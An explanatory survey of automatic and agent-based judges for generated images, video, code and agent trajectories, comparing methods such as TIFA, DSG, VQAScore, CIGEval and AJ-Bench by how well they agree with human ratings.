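# Agent-as-a-judge evaluation: can judges with skills and memory grade generated content better than a single model call?

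## How single-call judges and visual question-answering scorers grade an image

An automatic judge is a program that grades generated content, such as an image, a text or a piece of code, in place of a person. A single-call judge is a model that reads the item and the instructions once and returns a score, a preference or a critique. An agent judge carries out explicit checks, sometimes with tools, and uses their results before it reaches a verdict.

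Until 2023, CLIPScore was the usual automatic way to check a generated image against its prompt. It uses a model called CLIP to turn the prompt and the image into numerical vectors, then measures how closely the two point in the same direction. CLIP handles sentence structure poorly and can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", so the score is unreliable when it matters which object does what. The methods that replaced it question a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and replies in text. TIFA and DSG ask a list of questions, VQAScore asks a single question about the whole prompt, and a direct multimodal judge fills in a rubric. Agent judges borrow parts from all of these methods and need to outperform them.

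The prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" can serve as an example for all four. One hypothetical image made from it shows a completely dry dog standing on a beach next to the ocean. Another shows the beach and the ocean but no dog.

### A list of questions: TIFA and DSG

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, from whom the dog prompt comes, had the language model GPT-3 pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. The right answer to one is "yes", and the right answer to the other is the element itself. For wetness the pair is "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" The prompt has six elements (dog, wet, standing, beach, ocean, next to), which makes twelve questions. A text-only model then answers every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops those where it disagrees with GPT-3. When people checked 1,000 of the surviving questions,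 they found seven unreasonable. Finally a visual question-answering (VQA) model answers the remaining *N* questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers *â* that match the expected answers *a*:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Suppose all twelve questions survive the filter. The image of the dry dog fails the two questions about wetness and gets 10/12, or 0.83. The image of the empty beach should fail the eight questions that involve a dog and get 4/12, or 0.33. But "Is the dog wet or dry?" doesn't let the model answer that there is no dog, whereas the human annotators could choose "None of the above". If the model answers "wet", "standing" and "next to", the empty beach gets 7/12, or 0.58. If it also says "yes" to the three matching yes-or-no questions, the empty beach gets 10/12, the same as the dry dog.

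Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, built DSG to stop this. A language model first breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, then turns each into a yes-or-no question, then lists which questions depend on which. If the answer to a parent question is no, the procedure skips its children. The dog prompt gives seven questions when written out by hand: is there a dog, a beach, an ocean; is the dog wet; is it standing; is it on the beach; is it next to the ocean? The last four hang from the dog. The dry dog gets 6/7, or 0.86. The empty beach gets 2/7, or 0.29, as long as skipped questions count as failures. (If they simply left the average, the empty beach would have two out of three.)

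DSG also produces fewer duplicate questions than TIFA and fewer questions that mix facts. Duplicates give one part of the prompt extra weight, and a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is hard to interpret because the question mixes two facts. On a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged 97.5% of DSG's questions unique and 96.5% limited to one fact, compared with 65.4% and 78.5% for TIFA.

### One question: VQAScore

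Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, dropped the list. VQAScore inserts the prompt into a template, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no", and takes the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image, question})$$

The dry dog might get 0.4 and the empty beach 0.05. Nothing in the 0.4 points to wetness as the trouble.

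Lin and colleagues gave the open model LLaVA-1.5 questions that DSG had generated for Winoground, a hard test of matching captions to images. The model answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A scorer that counts answers raises an image's score for each of those errors. Using the probability of "yes" instead can help, because it can still be lower for the worse image even when the model would answer "yes" for both.

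### A rubric and a mark: the direct judge

A direct judge gets the image, the prompt and written criteria, and returns a mark, usually with a reason. The early model for images is VIEScore, from Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*. The judge writes its rationale and then gives sub-scores from 0 to 10 under two headings, match with the instructions (α) and visual quality (β). It rates quality from the image alone, because the prompt tended to confuse it, so strictly speaking there are two calls. Neither uses the result of a check made along the way, and the method therefore belongs with the single-call judges. The overall score takes the worst mark under each heading:

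$$O = \sqrt{\min(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_i)\cdot\min(\beta_1,\dots,\beta_j)}$$

If the dry dog gets 6 for its match with the prompt, 9 for naturalness and 8 for freedom from distortion, its overall score is √(6 × 8), or 6.9, where 8 is the lower of the two quality marks. If the empty beach gets 2 for its match and the same quality marks, its score is 4.0. Using the minimum stops a picture's beauty from hiding a missed instruction in an average, but only if the judge noticed the miss and marked it down.

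Across seven image tasks, GPT-4o's overall marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with human ratings. (Spearman correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures agreement on ranking.) This was close to the correlation between human raters, which was itself low at about 0.45. On plain text-to-image generation, GPT-4o equalled people at judging how well images matched the prompt, at 0.50, but lagged on visual quality, at 0.25 against 0.36. When Ku and colleagues added one worked example to the instructions, GPT-4o's correlation on visual quality across the seven tasks fell from 0.34 to 0.12, which is a concern for judges designed to rely on examples.

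Rubrics have since become more explicit. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) includes a typical one for grading written answers about images. The model has to analyse the picture, assess the answer and then print a score, and the rubric defines each mark from "Poor (1)" upwards.

### How well the scorers agree with people

The older comparisons mostly use TIFA160, a set of 160 prompts with images from five generators and human ratings from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. Cho and colleagues collected ratings on the same prompts and found lower correlations for TIFA, 0.46 at best and 0.35 with mPLUG, the VQA model behind the original 0.60. DSG reached 0.57, but its lead can't be credited to dependencies alone, because the two best results come from different VQA models, InstructBLIP for TIFA and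 Google's PaLI for DSG. The choice of VQA model affects the correlation about as much as the choice of method. With InstructBLIP answering for both, TIFA is slightly ahead, 0.46 to 0.44, while with PaLI, DSG leads 0.57 to 0.43.

VQAScore reaches 71.2% on TIFA160 with CLIP-FlanT5, a model that Lin and colleagues trained for the purpose. This figure is pairwise accuracy, the share of image pairs that the scorer orders as people did, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier correlations of 0.46 and 0.57. On the same measure, VQAScore beats DSG with LLaVA-1.5 (54.3%) and VIEScore with GPT-4V (63.9%).

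VQAScore's lead was much larger on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions and a scorer gets credit only if it matches them all correctly. When both methods used CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore got 46.0 and TIFA got 16.0, which is about chance. The question lists failed on sentences like "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", for which DSG produced "is the someone talking angrily?"

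*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested whether scores rank images in the order their errors imply. TIFA, DSG and VIEScore did not significantly beat CLIPScore, especially on errors that generators made naturally. The TIFA160 benchmark may make the newer scorers look better than they are, because it mixes weak generators such as minDALL-E with better ones, which probably makes many of its comparisons easy.

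All of these tests used generators that are now obsolete. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, went up to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Their 800 prompts come from templates and contain three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations; "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. They also introduced a scorer, Soft-TIFA, which combines the two older ideas. It puts one question per atom, as TIFA does, and keeps the probability *p* of the right answer, as VQAScore does. It then takes one of two means over the *K* atoms:

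$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{K} p_j\right)^{1/K}$$

For the dry dog, suppose six of the seven questions get 0.95 and the one about wetness gets 0.10. The arithmetic mean is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.69. The geometric mean drops more after a single failure, which suits a standard where one wrong atom makes the whole image wrong.

The test measure was AUROC, the percent chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Every method used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to answer the questions. "Rewritten" means the generator received a longer, more detailed version of the prompt.

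| Prompts | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | VQAScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| Rewritten | 94.4 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Both together | 94.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 91.6 |

So question lists lost badly in 2024 but won narrowly in 2025, most likely because the questions were better. In 2024 a language model had to split free-form sentences into questions, and the results were often nonsense. In GenEval 2 the same template generates both the prompt and the questions, so no question can be missing or garbled. This favors Soft-TIFA, since prompts from real users offer no such guarantee. The answering models had also improved much by then, which probably explains why even plain TIFA scores above 91.

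*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses harder prompts that leave the content implicit, such as an idiom, or a ball and a marble in a pool, where the image has to show one floating and the other sunk. For each prompt, a language model writes questions with a marking criterion, and a multimodal model describes the image and marks each question. Against human ratings of 640 images, the average Spearman correlations were 0.745 for the best pairing (GPT-5.1 writing the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro marking them), 0.583 for VQAScore and 0.451 for CLIPScore. On posters and infographics, CLIPScore beat VQAScore, 0.72 to 0.66.

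Only part of the gap between 0.745 and 0.583 comes from the questions themselves. The model that writes them also receives background notes, such as the meaning of the idiom, which VQAScore doesn't get. The choice of marker also contributes. With the same GPT-5.1 questions but LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 as the marker, the correlation drops to 0.635, which removes about two thirds of the advantage.

Recent papers still use scoring methods from 2023 and 2024, often with newer models. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports Soft-TIFA scores on all 800 GenEval 2 prompts alongside Gemini's rating of every atom. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) applies DSG's dependency rule to another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, and has two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, answer the questions separately. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that VQAScore separated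 generators less well with its original model, CLIP-FlanT5, than with GPT-4o, though the trends were similar. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) still reports TIFA scores from the older VQA models BLIP and GIT, although GIT agreed with people on only 79% of questions in the original TIFA tests.

### Where they go wrong

An image can score well despite missing a requirement, for two reasons. The language model that writes the questions may leave the requirement out, which Kamath and colleagues name as a weakness of TIFA on prompts with many parts. Or the image may fail a question, but averaging hides the failure. In GenEval 2, humans judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of atoms right but only 31.0% of whole prompts. The geometric mean gave Gemini 44.6, which is closer to the whole-prompt figure but still above it.

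VQA models were worse at judging counts, positions and text than colour. In 2023 tests by Cho and colleagues, three models' answers matched people's on 79 to 84% of questions about colour, 72 to 78% about spatial relations and 64 to 67% about counts. Agreement was only 14 to 25% for text inside the image, because a model would usually confirm the wording as long as the image contained some text. With the more recent Qwen3-VL, Soft-TIFA's scores for each skill largely follow human scores, including for counts of up to seven objects. The exception is verbs such as "chasing", which the model scores more strictly than people do.

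The tendency to answer "yes" also shows in total scores. Three generators scored 80 to 84% when PaLI answered the questions, but 59 to 66% when people answered the same ones. The gap was largest on prompts from real users, where Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 90% with PaLI's answers and 47% with human answers. Part of that gap comes from the questions, since people disagree about whether a city is "highly detailed".

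Single-call judges tend to bunch their scores. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and models write image prompts, tested current models as single-call judges on a five-point scale. They inflated many scores to 4 or 5, so they barely distinguished good samples from perfect ones. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and differed from them by 0.74 points on average. Giving the judge retrieved examples with human scores corrects much of this. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found the same leniency on AI-generated images, which people gave a mean of 2.39 and the models gave between 2.67 and 3.63. But the models scored hand-drawn sketches too harshly, so subtracting a constant would not correct their scores.

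A judge can also give the same output different marks on repeated calls. For text, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings for each response and found that at least one in five differed from the most frequent rating. That is enough to reverse a ranking when nearly all marks lie within a point or two. Marks also depend on the judge. *GENIUS* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B marked systematically lower than Gemini 3 Pro, although the differences between generators remained under both. A mean score of 3.8 is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

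A scorer can also become less accurate over time. The original GenEval, from 2023, locates objects with a detector and works out their positions from the boxes around them. It fails a correct "suitcase under a table" because the two boxes overlap. At its release it matched human judgement on 83% of images. By 2025 it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4 where people gave 93.1, an error of 17.7 points in a field where papers announce gains of two or three. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images from *EPIC* (2026), a method for steering image generators, that GenEval had failed, and it passed 190 of them. This also suggests that GenEval fails correct images, though the audit covered only the failures and no person checked it.

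VQAScore also becomes less reliable as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three generations of the Qwen vision models. Each model's scores agreed well with human judgments on image generators older than the model, but agreed less and less on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement was more stable, which they suggest is because its small questions are less sensitive to changes in how images look. They warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift from human judgments over a longer period.

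None of these scorers can take a closer look at part of an image before grading it. If the model assigns similar probabilities to four birds and five, TIFA records one answer and Soft-TIFA records a middling probability, but neither crops and enlarges the flock to count again. A direct judge can note in its rationale that the lettering is hard to read, but it must still give a mark from the same view of the image. Questions about the prompt also miss defects in things the prompt never mentioned, such as a malformed hand. *DynEval* (2026) scores prompt match and image quality together because existing scorers often miss such failures or treat them inconsistently.

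### What a fixed procedure is good for

The obvious advantage of static scorers is that they need little time and compute. TIFA with mPLUG took 1.6 seconds per image on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics card in 2023, well under the time a diffusion model needs to make the image. VQAScore uses one question, while TIFA averages about six. On GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA with an open model of 8 billion parameters beat VQAScore with GPT-4o, 94.5 to 91.2, so a more expensive scorer is not always more accurate. Fast scoring also makes it practical to score several images per prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scores four, which cut the standard error of its geometric-mean score from 1.3 points to 0.6 for one generator and from 2.4 to 1.2 for another.

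They are also repeatable. TIFA's benchmark includes 25,829 prewritten questions, so two laboratories using the same images and the same open VQA model should get the same score. Closed models can change or disappear between papers, so Kamath and colleagues recommend open ones.

The strongest argument, to my mind an underrated one in this literature, would be auditability.

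## Judges that gather evidence with tools

Unlike the scorers above, an agent judge with tools can examine the content more closely before it gives a mark. It chooses something to check, calls a tool and reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives its verdict. Several of the judges below write out this loop in the ReAct format, which cycles through a thought, an action and an observation. The tool might be an object detector, a web browser, a database query or another call to a vision-language model.

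How much a tool can help depends on where the deciding fact is. A browser can give the judge a fact it never had, whereas looking at the same image again can at most reveal something the judge missed.

### Following one edited image through CIGEval

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation*, built CIGEval mainly for images that start from more than a text prompt, such as a photo to edit, an object to include or an edge drawing to follow. The judge is GPT-4o in the main tests, and it has four tools:

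- Grounding uses an object detector to find a named object and returns the coordinates of a box around it.
- Difference compares two images pixel by pixel and returns the places where they differ.
- Highlight darkens everything outside a chosen region to a quarter of its original brightness. It usually follows Grounding or Difference.
- Scene Graph has GPT-4o write a structured list of the objects in an image, their attributes and their relationships.

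One test case is a picture of a bathroom with the instruction "Add water and flowers in the tub". CIGEval first splits the judgement into questions from a fixed list. For an edit, these are whether the new image follows the instruction and whether it leaves everything else alone. For the second question, the model calls Scene Graph to get an overview of the scene. The output includes a white, oval "smaller tub". The original picture has only one tub, which is round, so the generator has added another. CIGEval gives the edit 2 out of 10 for leaving the rest alone, and since its overall mark is the lowest of its sub-scores, the image can't get more than 2 overall. VIEScore, the single-call judge from Ku and colleagues, flagged some stray flowers around the bathroom but not the extra tub, and gave the edit 8 on the same question. Human raters had given the edit a low score.

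The tool that found the extra tub was GPT-4o describing a picture that GPT-4o also had to grade. The tub was already visible in the picture. The call added no outside information, but it made the model list the picture's contents before giving a mark. The loop is also short. In the published instructions, the model picks at most one tool for each question, with Highlight as an extra step, and then gives its mark.

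Wang and colleagues tested CIGEval on ImagenHub, a benchmark with 4,801 images from 29 generators and three human ratings per image. CIGEval's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.4625, compared with 0.4459 for VIEScore using the same model and 0.47 between the human raters. The gap between VIEScore and the human raters was only 0.024, and CIGEval closed about two thirds of it. These correlations cover only how well an image matches its instructions, so they can't be compared with the overall correlation of 0.40 that Ku and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

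| Task | VIEScore | CIGEval | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Editing from a text instruction | 0.406 | 0.409 | 0.423 |
| Editing inside a marked area | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.539 |
| New scene with a given object | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.478 |
| Swapping a given object into a photo | 0.480 | 0.519 | 0.489 |
| Combining two given objects | 0.452 | 0.493 | 0.593 |
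| Following an edge map, pose or similar guide | 0.497 | 0.540 | 0.544 |

The gain was about 0.04 on the last three tasks, where the judge has to compare several images, and less than 0.005 on the first three. The bathtub example comes from the second row, where the average gain was only 0.003, so it makes the tools look more useful than they usually were on that task. The largest gain was in the last row, even though CIGEval's instructions tell the model that the tools don't help with the edge maps and poses used there. Some of that gain probably comes from asking the questions separately, since VIEScore gives its sub-scores for instruction-following in a single call.

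Weaker models gained much more. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, the average correlation rose from 0.25 under VIEScore to 0.38 under CIGEval. By default, though, GPT-4o writes the scene graphs, so the small model may have benefited from a larger model's description of the image. Wang and colleagues then trained the small model on 2,274 of GPT-4o's evaluations, all within 0.3 of the human score on a scale from 0 to 1. On images outside the training set, its correlation was 0.46, slightly above VIEScore with GPT-4o. The trained judge is cheap to run, but its training data was selected using this benchmark's human ratings, which VIEScore did not use.

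In the tool ablation, Wang and colleagues removed one tool at a time on a sample of 50 images per task. The full system's correlation on this sample was 0.726, and it fell to 0.638 without Grounding, 0.647 without Scene Graph and 0.702 without Difference. I would not put much weight on these numbers, because it isn't clear why the sample gives 0.726 when the full benchmark gives 0.4625, and a loss of 0.09 from removing one tool is hard to reconcile with the full system beating VIEScore by 0.017. The ablation also doesn't include a more useful comparison, which would keep the separate questions and remove every tool.

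### Questions that depend on earlier answers

CIGEval's questions depend only on the task, but in two other systems the judge chooses its next question based on what it has already found.

*Evaluation Agent* (2024) applies this approach to a whole generator instead of a single image. *Open Evaluation Agent*, an extended version by Tian, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes the loop. A user asks about a generator in ordinary language. A planning model chooses a first aspect to test, another model prepares prompts for it, the generator makes a few images or videos, and a scoring tool grades them. The planning model reads the grades and either chooses the next aspect or writes up its conclusions.

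Suppose a user asks how well an image generator produces the requested number of objects. The planner might start with prompts for two or three apples. If those images are right, it can move on to seven apples, or to three apples and four pears. If they are wrong, trying seven would add little, so it might check whether the objects are at least recognisable. A fixed benchmark would include all of these prompts regardless of the early results.

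Evaluation Agent needs about 400 samples, compared with 4,730 for VBench, a standard benchmark for video generators, and takes about a tenth of the time. To test its accuracy, Tian and colleagues ran the agent ten times for each generator on each of 15 VBench dimensions and counted how often its conclusion fell in the same score range as the full benchmark's. On seven of these dimensions, including motion smoothness and aesthetic quality, it hit the exact range 54% of the time on average across four generators, and came within one range 87% of the time. Results varied widely. The agent placed VideoCrafter-0.9 correctly on subject consistency in all ten trials, but never placed Latte-1 correctly on background consistency. This accuracy seems good enough to find a generator's weak spots, but not to rank two generators with similar scores. The test also measures agreement with VBench's automatic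 scores, not with human judgments.

*VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026) uses a similar loop to improve one video at a time. One model looks at the video and its prompt and writes questions to be answered with a score from 0 to 100. A second model answers them. A third uses the low scores to rewrite the prompt, and the generator makes a new video. The loop then repeats with new questions based on the new video and prompt.

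One run started from the prompt "A timelapse of a flower bud blooming into a full flower". The first video showed a sharp, steady bud that never opened, and it scored 5 on the question about whether the bud bloomed. The rewritten prompt described petals that "separate, unfurl, and expand outward", so the next list of questions covered whether the petals did this and whether the bud opened wide. The new video scored 25 on the petals question but still 5 on the question about opening wide. After another rewrite, which described a bud that "rapidly bursts open", the video got an overall score of 100. Earlier answers affect later questions only through the prompt, because the model that writes the questions doesn't receive the earlier scores.

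The main results measure the videos, not the judge. With Gemini 3 Pro used for the questioning, the average score of the generator CogVideoX-5B rose by 11.57 points on the video benchmark T2V-CompBench and by 8.43 on VBench2, another video benchmark. Making five videos and keeping the one with the highest VQAScore raised the average by 6.81 and 4.97 points, respectively.

Song and colleagues also tested how many known flaws the questions caught. VQQA found 82% of them, and the same model found 70% when asked directly to identify the flaws. VQQA had a relevant question for 97% of the flaws, so in most of its misses the model asked about the right thing but then gave the video a passing mark. The reported precision of 99% measures only whether the questions were relevant to the video, not how often VQQA raised false alarms. Models also did all the marking in this test. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote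 the original analyses of the videos, GPT-5.2 extracted the flaws from them, and Gemini 3 Flash matched the flaws to the questions. Whether people would agree with VQQA's marks remains untested.

Detailed questions were less useful for choosing between videos. When Song and colleagues picked the best video from each run by its average mark across the questions, the benchmark score was 1.86 points lower than when they used a single overall mark.

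### Where the name comes from

The term "agent-as-a-judge" comes from research on code. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (October 2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues wanted to grade agents that build small AI programs. A single pass or fail at the end gives little idea of what went wrong. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to build a program that recognises emotions in speech, and one of its requirements is a file called recognition_accuracy.txt that contains the program's accuracy.

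Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a 30-minute limit. Three experts, all among the paper's authors, then judged whether the results met each requirement. Each pair of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the requirements, and the three debated their differences until they reached a consensus. The judging and debate took 86.5 hours in total.

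The judge had eight modules. For the speech task, the graph module would map the project's files, the locate module would find the accuracy file, the read module would open it, and the ask module would check whether it met the requirement. Working from the finished files alone, the judge agreed with the experts' consensus on 84 to 90% of requirements, depending on the coding agent. The average individual expert did about the same, at 85 to 89%, but had the advantage of having helped form the consensus.

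A single-call judge agreed with the consensus on 84% of requirements for MetaGPT, 65% for GPT-Pilot and 60% for OpenHands. Agreement was high for MetaGPT only because it met so few requirements that a judge could do well by rejecting nearly all of them. For OpenHands, the single-call judge did hardly better than the roughly 57% it would have scored by rejecting every requirement.

The agent judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours. Zhuge and colleagues estimated that the experts cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour, which seems a low rate for AI experts. The single-call judge took 11 minutes but cost $29.63, almost as much as the agent, because it read the material without selecting from it. At least part of the agent's advantage therefore came from choosing the right files to read, not just from having access to them.

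For the ablation, Zhuge and colleagues judged OpenHands with one module and added the others in turn, removing any that caused a large drop.

| Module added | What it does | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether the work meets a requirement | 65.0% |
| Graph | Maps the files and how they depend on each other | 76.0% |
| Read | Opens files, including images and documents | 82.2% |
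| Locate | Picks the files that a requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Search | Finds related snippets of code | 86.1% |
| Retrieve (without search) | Finds relevant steps in the coding agent's log | 90.2% |
| Planning | Chooses the next actions | 88.5% |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts for later use | 88.0% |

All of the gain came from the first four modules. Search lowered the score. It added the three snippets that best matched the requirement, which may have included irrelevant code, and the projects were so small that the judge could usually read all the code without it. A better search method reached 87.7%, still below the score without search. Retrieval made no difference for OpenHands but raised agreement from 83.9% to 86.6% for GPT-Pilot, so it stayed in the final design. Planning was unstable and made the evidence less consistent.

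Zhuge and colleagues expected memory to help because the requirements within a task depend on each other. They think it failed because one wrong verdict can lead to more, and because passing one requirement may have made the judge too ready to pass the next. But the last step in the table is a difference of only two requirements, at about 0.27 points each, on one coding agent. That is too little evidence to show that memory does harm, and later judges that keep notes across cases use memory differently.

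The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its coding agents ran on a model from May 2024 and produced projects of a few hundred lines. Zhuge and colleagues expected search to become more useful in larger projects. The study's lasting result is that access to the right file mattered far more than planning or memory.

### AJ-Bench: the same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a wider range of work. Its 155 tasks cover web search, data systems (files and databases), and office programs that the agent operates through the screen. For each of 516 trajectories, which are records of what an agent did on a task, the judge has to decide whether the agent succeeded. A single-call judge gets only the trajectory, while an agent judge can also browse the web or inspect the files, database or document, which the benchmark restores to the state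 the agent left them in.

In one search task, an agent had to find three films that opened on the same day in the United States and mainland China. It named *The Beekeeper* and gave January 12, 2024 as the date for both countries. A judge with only the record can check whether this sounds plausible, but the judge with a browser confirmed both dates on the film's Box Office Mojo and Wikipedia pages.

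The measure is F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of real successes it passes. Tools raised GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3, a gain of about 13 points each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools. Only DeepSeek with tools beat that score, by 2.2 points, although Shi and colleagues write that their agent judges consistently beat the best single-call judges. A strong enough model can evidently make up for a lack of tools on much of this benchmark.

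DeepSeek's scores rose as it was allowed more turns for checking, with most of the gain coming from the first few. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored higher at medium effort (76.0) than at high (73.8), and DeepSeek scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off.

A judge's F1 score can also rise while it still passes many failed attempts. On file tasks, DeepSeek passed 49% of failed attempts with tools and 50% without them. Its F1 rose because, with tools, it wrongly rejected only 9% of successful attempts, down from 30%. On the larger set of search tasks, tools raised the share of wrong answers it passed from 21% to 36%. GPT-5-mini did better on Excel tasks, where tools cut its false-pass rate from 37% to 9%. Anyone using such a judge to decide whether work is finished should check its false-pass rate before its F1 score.

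The remaining errors mostly happen after the tool call. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's mistakes into four types: failing to call a tool, calling the wrong one, misreading the result, and reasoning badly from correct evidence. The last two accounted for at least three quarters of the mistakes in every kind of task. More tools would not have helped in the following two cases. In the first, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge compared the files, found seven pairs, and saw that the agent had left one copy of each pair behind. It considered that the instructions might require moving both copies, but decided that the agent's reading was "defensible" and passed it. In the second, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network and changed the wrong thing. The judge read the whole file and followed the agent's change through the code, but never checked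 the layer that contained the bug.

### Creating the situation to judge

Sometimes a judge can't find the evidence it needs because the relevant event never happened. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, where they had 32 criteria for how characters in a life-simulation game should behave, such as responding sensibly to an insult or keeping a promise to fetch something. An ordinary session might pass without anyone insulting the character or asking it for anything.

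The judge joins the game as a member of the family. To test whether a character follows through on requests, it can ask "can you grab me a coffee?" and watch whether the character goes to get one or only agrees to. If the result is unclear, it can try again in a different way.

This online judge collected enough evidence for a verdict in 92% of cases. A single-call judge that read the record of an ordinary session did so in 56%, and an agent judge that could search the record did so in 54%. Searching didn't help when the event to be judged hadn't happened in the session. All three judges used GPT-5.4-mini. Counting cases without a verdict as wrong, agreement with human labels was 70% for the online judge, 40% for the searching judge and 33% for the single-call judge. Going by the published totals, the searching judge was right in roughly two thirds of the cases where it gave a verdict, about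 the same as the online judge, so most of the difference between them seems to come from how often each had enough evidence to judge. On conflicts, which rarely arise unprompted, the online judge agreed with people 96% of the time and the other two 17%.

An active judge can also give away the answer to its own question, for example by reminding a character of a promise while asking about it. Ryu and colleagues added a check that rejects such questions. The judge still caught only 60% of the behaviour that people marked as failing. It agreed with people only a third of the time on criteria about long-term memory, because the evidence was spread over a long history that no single question could recreate.

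### When the deciding fact is already in view

In AJ-Bench, tools added 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek on PowerPoint tasks, but only 2 and 6 on database tasks. This is probably because a record of clicks doesn't show what the finished slide looks like, while a record of database commands already contains much of what the judge needs. The PowerPoint figures come from only 42 trajectories, so the exact gains are uncertain.

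Tools sometimes made a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks when it could inspect the files. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 60.8 to 51.1 on one set of search tasks when it ran in a ReAct loop, but rose to 65.9 on the same tasks in a different loop. So a poor result with tools may come from the particular loop rather than from tools in general.

Extra input can do similar damage. On the office tasks, Shi and colleagues gave the judge screenshots, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both. Both together worked best for Excel, but screenshots alone worked best for Word. Zhuge and colleagues saw a larger effect when they gave their judges the coding agents' logs as well as the finished files. The single-call judge's agreement with the experts rose for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands but fell from 84% to 69% for MetaGPT. The agent judge retrieved only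 the relevant steps from the same logs, and its agreement on MetaGPT rose from 89% to 92%, so selecting evidence can help even when a judge already has access to all of it.

Images usually fall between these cases, because a fact can be in the picture but hard for the model to detect. That would explain why CIGEval's gains are largest for a weak model and for tasks that require a close comparison of several images. The same issue arises when a judge compares two finished text answers, since it often already has everything it needs.

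For the wet dog on the beach, a tool can at most zoom in on the fur. But if the prompt names a particular building, a judge that doesn't know the building can't tell from the image alone whether the generator drew it correctly. The judge needs a reference photo, which a search tool could find.

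## Splitting a judgement into separate skills

A reference photo helps a judge check whether a generated image shows the right building, but not whether a shop sign is misspelled or a hand has six fingers. These checks need different procedures, so some judges divide the work into skills. Each skill is a self-contained routine that covers one aspect of quality and has its own instructions and output. The main example for images is AtelierJudge, the evaluator in the prompt-writing benchmark *AtelierEval*.

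### How AtelierJudge divides the work

The benchmark has 360 tasks, 120 in each of three categories. In an open-ended task, the prompter gets a wordy brief, such as a hotel chain's request for art prints of mountains at sunset, and has to work out what the picture should show. A constrained task lists exact requirements, such as colours, layout, counts and wording. An imitation task gives only a target picture, which the prompter has to describe well enough for a generator to make something similar. A submission consists of the prompt and an image a generator made from it.

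AtelierJudge first screens the submission for unsafe content. It then grades the prompt and the image separately, and for each it keeps quality ratings separate from yes-or-no requirements.

| | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Requirements, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Clarity, detail, use of visual terms, turning abstract aims into visible things | Does the prompt ask for each requirement? |
| Image | Mood, composition, colour and lighting, freedom from defects | Does the image meet each requirement? |

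The task's category determines which quality skills run. There are three for prompts, one per category, but only two for images, because the goal of an imitation task is to match the target, not to make a beautiful picture. Each skill gives all four of its marks in one call, using similar cases that people have already graded.

Experts wrote a fixed checklist of requirements for each task. Each requirement appears twice, once for the prompt and once for the image. AtelierJudge reports the share of items met, from 0 to 1, separately from the quality marks.

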